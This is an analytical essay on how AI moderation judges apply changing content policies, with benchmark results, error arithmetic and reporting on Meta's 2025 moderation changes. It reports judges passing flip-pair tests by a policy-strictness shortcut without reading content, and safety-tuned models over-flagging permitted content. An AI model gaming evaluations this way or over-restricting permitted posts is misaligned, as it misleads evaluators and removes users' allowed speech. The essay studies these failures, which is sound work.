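A flip pair rules out a judge that ignores the policy, but a judge could still pass without using the content if one policy is nearly always the stricter of the two. It would only have to block everything under that policy and allow everything under the other.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on Civil Comments partly fit this pattern. It got both verdicts right on 72% of comments when appearance and intention required opposite verdicts, but on only 39% when they required the same one. It caught 91% of the comments that the appearance criterion forbids but also wrongly flagged many others, and it rarely flagged anything for intention. Being strict under one criterion and lenient under the other was enough to get many flip pairs right. Zhang and colleagues could detect this only because they also scored the pairs that should not flip.

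The same shortcut may help on PolicyShiftBench, where a family-safe policy is usually stricter than one for a creative community. Each prompt mixes seven policies, which makes the shortcut harder to exploit, since a strict rule on violence does not forbid a nude painting. The shortcut fails altogether on pairs like the steak under the halal and Indian policies, because neither policy is stricter than the other. Running a judge on the policies without the images would show how well the shortcut works, but the team reports no such test.

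Another way to catch it is to hold the policy fixed and change the content slightly. SafeEditBench, by Piao and colleagues, contains 62 pairs of images. In each pair, one image is harmful and the other is a copy in which an image editor has altered only the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies, from one that permits almost everything to one that forbids even a kiss. A judge that responds only to how strict a policy sounds would give both images in a pair the same verdict.

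QwenGuard-7B, a guard model trained on one fixed set of rules, scores 84.6 on the benchmark that goes with those rules, compared with 57.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model from the same family. On SafeEditBench, where the rules are new to it, QwenGuard-7B scores 32.8 and the general model scores 48.7. QwenGuard-7B also tends not to follow the requested answer format, which may lower its score.

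Piao and colleagues also trained a model on one policy at a time. Ordinary training on the most permissive policy produced a judge that always answered "safe", as expected from training data that contained no violations. It was right on every image under that policy and caught no violations under the other four. Training on the strictest policy raised the score on that policy from 70.3 to 84.4 and lowered the score on the most permissive one from 47.5 to 40.7. Most of the weakness on permissive policies was there before training, although the team calls such drops severe.

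SafeEditBench reports a score for each policy and the average. It doesn't report how often a judge got both images in a pair right, or both verdicts when the policy changed, so its published scores don't make full use of the design. They are still a useful outside check on PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which scores 61.7, 13 points above the model it was built from. On PolicyShiftBench, its F1 rose by 56 points, which suggests that much of what it learned is specific to that benchmark's style of policy.

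### Are flip pairs too rare to matter?

The verdict on almost every image in PolicyShiftBench depends on the policy, while most posts on a real platform are harmless under any policy. One could object that the benchmark exaggerates the problem by testing judges on unusual cases.

PSS would be a poor estimate of a judge's accuracy on ordinary traffic. But errors on the few posts that a revision affects barely change overall accuracy, as the frozen judge showed. A random sample of traffic would also contain too few of those posts to measure accuracy on them separately, which is a good reason to collect them deliberately.

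Not all the cases in the benchmark are hard to judge. A photo of someone in a bikini clearly breaks a policy against swimwear and complies with one that allows it. People got nearly nine in ten items right, including those under held-out policies.

The objection is stronger for posts that a revision does not affect. Suppose a revision flips the correct verdict on 20 of every 1,000 posts, and a frozen judge that was 95% accurate under the old rules now gets 19 of those wrong. Another judge gets all 20 right but, after reading the new policy, wrongly changes its verdict on about 3% of the other 980. It makes 29 new errors, 10 more than the frozen judge. PSS counts only flip pairs, and PolicyShiftBench contains almost no images on which all the policies agree, so this judge could have a perfect PSS even though it would make more new errors than the frozen judge on ordinary traffic.

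## Tests on a platform's revised rules and on community rules

A test can also count a judge's errors on posts that a revision doesn't affect, if every post in a large collection has labels under both the old and new rules. Lu and colleagues ran such a test at Xiaohongshu to evaluate CaseLaw, their system that decides by looking up similar cases.

### A simulated revision at Xiaohongshu

The team's benchmark, MFO-RedNotes, contains 50,000 public posts on antagonism between men and women. Expert moderators rated each post safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. For example, a restrained opinion on a controversial topic is low-risk, while explicit abuse or deliberate provocation is high-risk. The team then lowered the risk rating of posts that met one of the four exemptions described earlier, such as the one for legal education. This changed 10,000 labels (20%) without changing any of the posts.

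Lu and colleagues used the exemptions only to simulate a revision for this test. The new labels show how specialists would apply a realistic change to a rule. They don't account for users changing what they post after a live revision, or for moderators having to work out what the new wording means as cases arrive.

The team compared six systems. Three use the same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The zero-shot version gets only the policy in its prompt, the fixed few-shot version gets similar decided posts from a library that never changes, and the third version is fine-tuned on labelled posts. The others are Llama Guard, CaseLaw and Class-RAG, the design from Meta that passes retrieved examples to a fine-tuned model. The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over the four ratings:

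| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Fixed few-shot | 64.9 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 50.1 |
| Zero-shot | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |

The systems rank in the same order before and after the revision, so an operator who chose the system with the highest old score would also have chosen the best one for the new rules. But the operator could not have told from the old scores how far each system would fall. Class-RAG was 5 points behind CaseLaw in precision before the revision and 17 points behind afterwards. Among the five systems other than CaseLaw, those that started with higher precision lost more of it, from about 4 points for zero-shot to 13 for Class-RAG.

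### How close the systems came to a frozen judge

Frozen judges would produce the same pattern, since a frozen judge with a higher old score has more to lose. The earlier formula for the drop assumed two possible verdicts. With four ratings, a frozen judge that was wrong about a post before the revision is right afterwards only if its wrong answer happens to be the new label. If its old accuracy is $a$ and a fifth of the labels change, its new accuracy $a'$ must therefore lie in the range

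$$0.8a \;\le\; a' \;\le\; 0.8a + 0.2(1-a)$$

This again assumes that the judge was as accurate on the posts whose ratings change as on the rest. The four ratings seem to be about equally common in the test, so average recall reasonably approximates accuracy.

We can also estimate each system's accuracy on the changed posts. If its accuracy on the other 80% stayed the same, this is $(a' - 0.8a)/0.2$. These estimates are rough because dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the averages by up to five.

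| System | Range for a frozen judge (%) | Actual recall after (%) | Estimated accuracy on changed posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 67–70 | 83 | 79 |
| Class-RAG | 63–67 | 66 | 16 |
| Fine-tuned | 61–66 | 66 | 22 |
| Fixed few-shot | 52–59 | 54 | 9 |
| Llama Guard | 47–55 | 50 | 15 |
| Zero-shot | 40–50 | 46 | 31 |

All the systems except CaseLaw fall within the range for a frozen judge, including the zero-shot model, even though it had the policy in its prompt. That model was right on about 31% of the changed posts, compared with 25% for random guessing among four ratings. But it was also wrong half the time under the original policy, so its result is weak evidence about policy-conditioned judges that start from a higher score.

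Llama Guard's precision on the "safe" rating fell from 66.3% to 61.0% once the exemptions applied. The exemptions only lower ratings, so safe posts stay safe, and some posts that Llama Guard had wrongly rated safe would now deserve that rating. If it gave the same verdicts both times, its precision could only have stayed level or risen. Either some labels went up as well as down, or the team changed how it translated Llama Guard's categories into the four ratings. Lu and colleagues don't explain the fall, so the comparison with a frozen judge is only approximate.

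### How relabelled cases change a verdict

CaseLaw avoided most of the drop because its library received moderators' new labels. It retrieves the 16 cases most similar to a post, and each case votes on the post's rating if its similarity passes that case's threshold. Suppose a user writes about a breakup she regrets, in words that sound bitter about men. A case with a threshold of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.87 to her post gets no vote. If 11 of the 16 cases pass their thresholds, and six vote "mid-risk" and five vote "safe", CaseLaw rates the post mid-risk.

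If two labels had tied, the team would have chosen the one whose cases were more similar to the post on average. The team set each threshold by testing values on separate posts and balancing missed violations against false alarms.

Now suppose the platform exempts posts that express painful feelings without hostility, and moderators relabel two of the six mid-risk cases in the library as safe. If the same post comes in again, the same 11 cases vote, but the result is now "safe" by seven to four. The result changes even though CaseLaw's two frozen models are the same and neither was given the exemption.

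This method needs a large and balanced library. Under the original policy, CaseLaw's average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3%. Revising the policy can make the library less balanced, since exemptions move cases from higher ratings to lower ones. A rule against something nobody has posted before would be even harder to handle, because the library would contain no cases to relabel.

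### What each system learned about the revision

CaseLaw's library came from the 40,000 training posts. If the changed labels are spread evenly, about 8,000 of them are in that library, so CaseLaw may have received thousands of expert verdicts under the new policy before the second test.

The fixed few-shot model started with the same library but kept the old labels, so its examples still reflected the old policy. Llama Guard ran as originally released. The zero-shot model received the policy as text, presumably with the exemptions added. The fine-tuned model was trained with policy information in its context, but Lu and colleagues don't report retraining it on the revised labels.

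Class-RAG is the most important case, because operators can edit its library too. Lu and colleagues don't report whether they relabelled the library. If they didn't, the 13-point drop shows only that Class-RAG keeps applying the old rules when its examples are labelled under them. If they did, the drop would fit Meta's label-swapping experiment, in which the model's weights mostly overrode the library when the library labelled unsafe content as safe.

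The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of CaseLaw's method from the effect of the new information it received. Testing a few-shot model with the relabelled library and a fine-tuned model retrained on the same labels would have helped. CaseLaw's 5-point lead over Class-RAG before the revision is probably a better measure of the method's advantage than the 17-point lead afterwards.

The result does support the more limited claim that a platform can carry out a revision by relabelling cases, without retraining, and keep about the same accuracy. How much work this takes is unclear. Lu and colleagues describe how moderators would search the library for affected cases, but they don't report how many cases such a search misses. If they copied the benchmark's new labels into the library, the experiment skipped the search. They also tested their own system, on a single revision that only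 relaxed the rules in one area of risk.

### How much rules vary between communities

Reddit has a wider range of rules because volunteer moderators write separate ones for each community, or subreddit. The potato comment would be welcome in r/RoastMe, which encourages satirical insults about someone's appearance, but would break the civility rules of most other subreddits.

In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 communities between 2018 and 2023. The median community had seven rules, and 95% had between two and 14. About 75% of communities had a rule about spam or low-quality posts, and 72% had one about respect for others, but only 20% had one about divisive subjects such as politics.

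About 21% of communities had rules that treat users differently for identical content, for example by requiring moderators' approval before someone can post. The correct verdict under such a rule depends on who is posting, so it can't be determined from a benchmark that contains only posts.

Rules also change over time: in the same study, a community's rules went an average of 378 days without any change in wording. Many edits would not have changed the verdict on any post, so correct verdicts change less often than this. Still, a benchmark labelled under one community's rules could easily be out of date after a year or two.

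Some edits to subreddit rules were large. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) sorted the rules of 2,281 subreddits into 12 categories, using archived pages from 2011 to 2023. They found 2,691 cases in which at least half of a community's mix of categories changed between consecutive archived pages. They also grouped communities into seven types, from minimalist ones with few rules to strict ones that regulate format, spam and relevance. Communities moved to a heavier type 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times, an average of about one move per community.

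These counts are probably too high. A language model sorted the rules, and in a check it agreed with the majority of human coders on only 67% of them. Some apparent changes may therefore be rewordings that the model put in a different category. Rules about enforcement changed most often, and those may not affect which posts are allowed. Rules about harassment and off-topic posts were among the most stable.

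About 41% of the moves were towards lighter rules, although Van Koevering and colleagues call the trend towards heavier rules irreversible. A judge on Reddit would therefore have to cope with both stricter and looser rules, whereas the CaseLaw study tested only a revision that loosened them.

### Applying the rules of 2,000 communities

In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply rules like these. They took moderators' public replies to users, such as "Your comment violates Rule 2", and matched each reply to the most similar rule of that community. A language model then checked that the reply announced a violation. The resulting dataset has 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules from 1,989 communities in nine languages.

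The team paired each violation with a comment that no moderator had objected to, taken from the same discussion. The judge is given one comment at a time, with the community's description and all its rules, and must either choose the rule the comment breaks or answer "No rules broken". Half the comments are permitted, so a judge that always answers "No rules broken" is right 50% of the time.

GPT-5.2 was right 57.6% of the time when it also saw the discussion, the original post and any images. This extra material added less than three points to its accuracy. With it, GPT-5.2 named the correct rule for 42.6% of violations and correctly allowed 72.7% of permitted comments. The open models, from the Qwen3-VL family, scored between 45% and 52% with the same material.

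Kachwala and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than the trivial baseline, which understates its performance a little. The baseline always answers "No rules broken", so it never finds a violation, while GPT-5.2 often picked the right rule from a list of seven or eight. The test also counts some useful verdicts as mistakes. In a discussion about a hotel in Santa Monica, one user told another "You must work for Dell" and called someone a "right wing a-hole". The moderators cited their rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, so it got no credit, although it would have flagged the comment.

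Its accuracy was 69% on items involving civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort posts. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models learn universal standards in training and do poorly on local ones. This would fit the habit Dong and colleagues saw in their tests with constructed rule sets. But the evidence for Kachwala and colleagues' explanation is weak. Across all types of rule, the correlation between how widespread a type was and how well models did on it ranged from only 0.11 to 0.40, and it was statistically significant for just one of the models.

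Some of the errors may come from the labels. The moderators' replies date from before March 2023, but the rules are the ones that the communities had in November 2025. Rules stay the same for about a year on average, so most of these communities have probably edited theirs in between. If a community has since banned something, a comment that moderators rightly left alone in 2020 may now break a rule, but its gold label is still "No rules broken". Moderators may also never have read some of the comments that are labelled as permitted.

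Three of the researchers checked 100 of the violations against the moderators' replies and found 96 labelled correctly. This shows that the labels match what moderators decided at the time, but the check didn't measure how often a person would reach the same decision from the comment and the rules. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the gap between 57.6% and 100% a better judge could close.

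PluRule also doesn't test judges on the same comment under two communities' rules, so it has no flip pairs. A low score could mean that a judge can't follow local rules or that the comments are hard to judge under any rules.

*Asking For It* reports more favourable results for small question-answering models trained on Reddit and Lemmy data and given a community's full set of rules. These models reportedly generalised well to communities and rules absent from their training data. The results don't contradict PluRule's, because the data differ, but they suggest that training on many communities' rules helps more than PluRule's results for general models would imply.

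### Written rules or past decisions

CaseLaw works from past decisions, while GPT-5.2 worked from written rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compared the two kinds of guidance within the same judge. System One Models read ordinary text, like a language model, but return a choice with probabilities instead of writing an answer. The study gave two of them, Jev and Laya, the written rules, five similar past decisions from the same community or platform, or both.

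It used three measures:

- **Exact-match accuracy** is the share of all items on which the judge names the right rule or correctly answers that no rule is broken.
- **Violating-rule recall** is the share of violations for which the judge names the right rule.
- **No-violation recall** is the share of permitted items that the judge leaves alone.

Besides PluRule, the study used HateModerate, a set of sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. About 59% of its test sentences break the policy. The table shows Jev's results as percentages. The no-violation figures for HateModerate are calculated from the other published figures.

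| Test | Guidance | Exact-match accuracy | Violating-rule recall | No-violation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Rules | 52.7 | 37.1 | 68.3 |
| | Rules and past decisions | 65.1 | 62.3 | 67.8 |
| | Past decisions | 72.5 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| PluRule, whole test set | Rules | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| | Rules and past decisions | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| | Past decisions | 58.3 | 26.5 | 90.0 |
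| HateModerate | Rules | 29.4 | 27.6 | 32 |
| | Rules and past decisions | 51.6 | 54.3 | 48 |
| | Past decisions | 50.9 | 44.1 | 61 |

Adding past decisions to the written rules raised Jev's exact-match accuracy by about 12 points in the six largest communities, 5 on the whole PluRule test set and 22 on HateModerate. The 95% confidence intervals are within two points of these figures. Laya gained 9 points on HateModerate and 1 on the whole PluRule test set. It lost 1 point in the six communities, where it had named the right rule for only 1.6% of violations with the written rules alone. The benefit of past decisions therefore depends on the model, and results from two unusual models aren't enough to estimate how large it would be for a strong general one.

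The rows for past decisions alone need more careful reading, because Jev had fewer answers to choose from. It could pick only "No rules broken" or a rule that one of the five retrieved decisions had cited. If none of the retrieved comments had broken a rule, "No rules broken" was the only option.

This matters most on the whole PluRule test set, which includes all 1,989 communities. Only 861 of them appear in the training data that supplied the past decisions. The other 1,128 have one test pair each, and together those pairs make up 40% of the test. For those pairs, Jev had no past decisions to consult and could only answer that no rule was broken, so it got every permitted comment right and missed every violation. This helps explain why its no-violation recall is 90% and its violating-rule recall only 26.5%.

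Jev's accuracy of 58.3% was still slightly above GPT-5.2's on the same benchmark. An operator who looked only at accuracy might prefer Jev, even though GPT-5.2 named the right rule for far more violations. New communities and new rules start without past decisions, so Jev's weakness at naming the right rule would show up most when a platform needed its judge to adapt.

### Does the judge still read the rules?

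Mazzoni and Failla also replaced the names of HateModerate's policies with arbitrary codes. They gave Jev five past sentences labelled with these codes and had it choose a code for a new sentence, without describing what the codes meant. Its exact-match accuracy was 52.5%, slightly higher than the 50.9% it reached with the real names. Adding the written definitions of the retrieved policies to the real names left accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.8%.

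Jev could do about as well by matching a sentence to similar labelled examples as it could when given the policy's wording. That is good enough while the labels match the current rules, but after a revision, a judge that relies on such matching would probably keep applying the old rules until someone relabelled its examples. The study didn't test this, because neither PluRule nor HateModerate includes a revision. The closest evidence comes from the fixed few-shot model at Xiaohongshu, which was right on only about 9% of the posts whose labels had changed.

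Past decisions can also supply information that the written rules leave out. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that subreddits often use implicit standards. It extracts these standards from records of past moderation as tables of words and phrases, each scored by how strongly it is associated with removal. The tables performed about as well as neural moderation models. A model trained on a community's past removals may therefore learn little more than which expressions its moderators tend to remove. It would pick up some unwritten norms, but its decisions might stay the same when the community changed one of them.

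Moderators also apply the same rule inconsistently, and Mazzoni and Failla warn that retrieved decisions can reproduce this inconsistency or bias. If one moderator of the coding forum removes jokes about faces and another allows them, a judge that retrieves past decisions might remove or allow the potato comment depending on which moderator handled the most similar examples. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by having expert moderators recheck one another's work, but most volunteer communities don't have the resources to do that.

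The four constructed policies that Dong and colleagues wrote list everything they forbid and permit the rest, so a judge is given the complete rules. On Reddit, a judge may interpret "No low-effort posts" correctly but not have enough information to tell how much effort the moderators expect. Its mistakes on real rules can therefore come from missing information as well as from a failure to follow the rules, and better instruction-following would fix only the second kind.

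## Over-restriction and under-enforcement

A judge that ignores the rules or lacks the information to apply them ends up either removing what the policy allows (over-restriction) or leaving up what the policy forbids (under-enforcement). Neither term depends on how harmful the content is. The esports chat's policy allows insults about looks, so a judge that leaves them up is right, even if someone thinks the policy should ban them.

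### Which revision causes which error

When a platform loosens a rule, a judge that still follows the old one keeps removing posts that are now allowed, so over-restriction rises. When it tightens a rule, such a judge leaves up posts that are now forbidden, so under-enforcement rises. Each revision also makes a few of the judge's old mistakes correct, because loosening allows some posts it wrongly left up and tightening forbids some it wrongly removed.

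A revision can also loosen one rule and tighten another. Suppose the coding forum starts allowing jokes about looks and bans jokes about accents. Users post 1,000 of each in a month, and a frozen judge removes 700 of each because both have the same mocking tone. Under the old rules, it wrongly removed 700 jokes about accents and missed 300 about looks. Under the new rules, it wrongly removes 700 jokes about looks and misses 300 about accents.

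Both error counts are the same as before, so accuracy, precision, recall and F1 don't change. But the errors now harm different users. People who joke about looks lose posts that the forum allows, and people with accents put up with jokes that it forbids.

### One million posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 10,000 (1%) break its rules. Its judge catches 80% of the violations and wrongly removes 0.2% of the allowed posts. The platform then loosens a rule, which makes 2,000 of the 10,000 violations permissible. The table also shows the effect of instead tightening a rule so that 2,500 allowed posts become violations. In both cases, the judge stays the same, and before the change it was as accurate on the posts whose status changes as on the rest.

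| | Before | After loosening | After tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10,000 | 8,000 | 12,500 |
| Posts removed | 9,980 | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Correct removals | 8,000 | 6,400 | 8,005 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,980 | 3,580 | 1,975 |
| Missed violations | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,495 |
| Precision | 80.2% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 80.0% | 64.0% |
| F1 | 80.1% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

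The loosened rule adds 1,600 wrongful removals and takes away 400 missed violations. The tightened rule adds 2,495 missed violations and takes away five wrongful removals. F1 falls to 71.2% in both cases. The reason is easiest to see when F1 is written in terms of correct removals ($TP$), wrongful removals ($FP$) and missed violations ($FN$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 adds false positives and false negatives together, so an operator can't tell from it how many of each the judge made. Precision and recall distinguish the two, because the loosened rule lowers only precision and the tightened rule lowers only recall. The tightening column is probably too pessimistic, since newly forbidden posts tend to resemble posts that were already forbidden, so a real judge would catch more than 0.2% of them.

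The frozen judge removes 9,980 posts in every column, whereas a judge that applied the loosened rule with the original error rates would remove only about 8,380. A drop in removals after a loosening can therefore be a sign that the judge is following the new rule, and errors can increase even when the number of removals stays the same.

### Do models lean one way?

Some models lean towards one kind of error before any rule changes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by five Google employees, reports that some models flag too much content as abusive and others too little. The survey takes this finding from *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection* (2025) by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, a different team from the one behind DECO.

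The models that flagged too little, such as Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained on many tasks phrased as written instructions. The paper links their leniency to training data in which most examples were labeled "not abusive". The models that flagged too much, such as LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The paper attributes their strictness to safety tuning that taught them to err on the side of caution. Both tendencies held across several datasets and prompts.

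The leniency is consistent with *Hatevolution*, where FLAN-T5-small appears to have labelled every Reddit post as not hateful. But the two groups also differ in their underlying models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning. The models are several generations old. And "too much" here means more than the datasets' own labels call for, an amount that a platform with stricter rules might consider about right.

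More recent models have erred in both directions. Several raised false alarms under the permissive esports policy, while GPT-5.4 mostly let forbidden images through when policies banned things like tattoos. The direction seems to depend on the policy as well as the model. A judge that flags too much has an advantage when rules tighten and a disadvantage when they loosen, so a platform would want to know which way its judge errs before changing a rule.

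One judge can also be too strict on some kinds of content and too lenient on others. Kath and colleagues cite work in which models flagged harmless statements that mentioned minority groups and missed abuse in euphemistic or indirect language. Moving the cut-off for flagging content would reduce one problem but make the other worse.

### Meta's rule change in January 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its rules and its enforcement at the same time. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, it dropped restrictions on some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people. It also set its automated systems to focus on severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and to review lesser ones only after a user reported them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but would also mistakenly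 take down fewer posts by innocent people.

Information Age's *Meta TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission* reports that the number of hate speech items Facebook acted on then fell by 79%, from about 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. On Instagram, it fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. An Australian royal commission asked Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, to explain the drop. The exhibits listed in the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Hearing Day 6* (2026) include a statement from Good and graphs from Meta's transparency reports.

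Some of the 4.6 million missing actions on Facebook would have targeted posts that the new rules allow, and leaving those up is correct. Others would have targeted posts that the new rules still forbid but nobody reported, which is under-enforcement. Still others would have been mistakes under either set of rules. Shepparton News reports that Good told the commission the old system had made this kind of mistake with Jewish users who were speaking out against antisemitism. Estimating the size of each group would require relabeling, under the 2025 rules, a sample of the posts that Facebook removed in late 2024.

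Meta answers the charge of under-enforcement by citing prevalence, an estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. A spokesman said that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). But once a platform permits a kind of insult, that insult no longer counts as a violation, so prevalence could stay level while users saw more of what the old rules had banned.

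The same article describes contrary evidence from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before and after the change, and found that violent threats quadrupled. It says Meta was failing to enforce its own rules. If so, the extra threats are a result of under-enforcement, not of the looser rules. However, a new US administration took office in the same month, so people may have been posting more threats anyway. Meta's claim about prevalence could still be true, since comments aimed at lawmakers are a tiny part of Facebook.

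### Did Meta make fewer mistakes?

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that US enforcement mistakes fell by more than 75%. Social Media Today objects that a company removing far less content will make fewer mistakes anyway. Removals of hateful conduct on Facebook fell by 79%, and if the share of removals that were wrong stayed the same, wrongful removals would also have fallen by 79% without any improvement in judgment. The two figures cover different sets of decisions, so they can't show how much of Meta's improvement came from removing less.

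Precision doesn't change merely because the number of removals does. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a global precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in 11 on Facebook was wrong.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more flattering figure, stating that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. The two figures use different totals. In the million-post example, the 1,980 wrongful removals before the revision are 0.2% of all posts but 20% of removals. Meta's platforms are so large that even a tiny share is many posts. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 show more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

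There is no equivalent figure for under-enforcement. The hateful-conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a "proactive rate", which is the share of the violations Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported them. This rate is easy to mistake for recall, but it leaves out violations that Meta never found, so a platform could have a proactive rate of 99% and still miss most violations.

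### Language models in place of reviewers

Meta then shifted many moderation decisions from human reviewers to language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays Financial Times reporting, says the models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. Decisions made before January 2025 followed stricter rules, so unless Meta left them out or relabelled them, the models may have learned to remove posts that Meta now allows.

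Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers had produced the first column of the million-post table, and "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the new systems would wrongly remove about 1,720 posts instead of 1,980 and miss 1,200 violations instead of 2,000. Both errors would fall, which changing the cut-off alone could not achieve.

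The claim is hard to check. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the tests were internal and that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. In March 2026, Meta had promised to put AI first only once it consistently beat the existing methods in all tests, and an average improvement doesn't show that it met that condition. The average also doesn't show how the AI performed on posts affected by a recent rule change.

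Some further evidence suggests that language models reduced under-enforcement. Meta credits them with lowering the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. But Meta announced in March that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, any violations that both overlook will be left out of the estimate.

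In November 2026, anonymous Meta employees gave the Guardian a less favourable account. They said the company's AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Some teams had lost about half their staff, and users found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. Their account is anecdotal and doesn't establish that language models were at fault. Meta's system also includes older filtering and classification algorithms, according to Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

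Both accounts could be right. A system can improve on average while getting worse in smaller languages. It may also make more decisions than the people it replaced. If it made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, the number of mistakes would rise by 74%.

### What takedown counts leave out

Critics of Meta often cite the records of Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship of gender and social-justice movements. Cooperativa's *Más de 50 organizaciones denuncian ola de censura en plataformas de Meta* (2025) reports that the group counted 81 account removals and severe restrictions in 2024 and 210 in 2025. The group recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Arab 48 compares the 657 with the 210, but the 210 were all on Meta's platforms, and Infobae attributes only 514 of the 657 to Meta. Counting only those 514, the monthly rate was still almost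 five times as high as in 2025.

Worse judgment by AI is only one possible explanation for a rise that large. The group can record only the incidents it hears about, and press coverage in December 2025 probably made more people aware of the group. The count includes both correct and mistaken removals, and some removals may have followed a rule or an order. The 2026 incidents include accounts in Brazil, where Meta says that most account removals complied with court orders or election rules.

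Meta acknowledged errors in the 2025 suspensions and said it had restored more than half of the accounts the group had highlighted. This is evidence of over-restriction, but the restored share can't be generalized to accounts that nobody highlighted. Wells reports in *LGBTQ+ and abortion organisations claim Meta is silencing their accounts* that Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University, sees a pattern of public criticism prompting reversals. The count of incidents also contains no posts that Meta should have removed and didn't, so it can't show whether under-enforcement rose or fell.

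Platforms' own counts have the same weakness, because they can rise when the rules change even if the judge gets no better or worse. In India, Meta restricted 41,400 items under local law in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) traces the surge to amended government rules, which widened what Meta had to restrict and cut the deadline for acting on a notice from 36 hours to two.

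Even estimates of prevalence can shift when the content doesn't. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which the company attributes to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. In the same update, Meta announced the first deployment of its more advanced AI and said it would now remove QAnon and Antifa content when it came with signals of a threat. If removals of such content later rise or fall, the new rule and the new system will both be possible causes.

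Independent reviewers can get closer to measuring error by comparing each removal with the platform's policy. Appeals Centre Europe does this for disputes that users in the European Union bring against platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), its reviewers disagreed with about 65% of the disputed removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services.

That rate applies only to removals that users chose to contest. Suppose 9% of all removals were wrong, as Meta's overall precision on Facebook would suggest. Reviewers would still find 65% of disputes justified if users whose posts were wrongly removed were about 19 times as likely to complain as users whose posts were correctly removed. The Centre also covers several platforms and doesn't establish whether a person or a model made each decision. For most disputes over suspended accounts, platforms don't supply the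 content, so nobody outside the platform can check the decision.

### Should a platform tolerate more of one error?

A platform can choose which error to risk by setting a different cut-off for each category of content. Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks the rules, $c_o$ the cost of wrongly removing it and $c_u$ the cost of wrongly leaving it up. Removing the post has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_o$, and leaving it up has an expected cost of $p\,c_u$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

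$$p > \frac{c_o}{c_o + c_u}$$

If missing a terrorist recruitment post is nine times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, the platform should remove any post with more than a 10% probability of being a violation. If wrongly removing an argument about immigration is three times as bad as missing a violation, the cut-off rises to 75%. These cut-offs work only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

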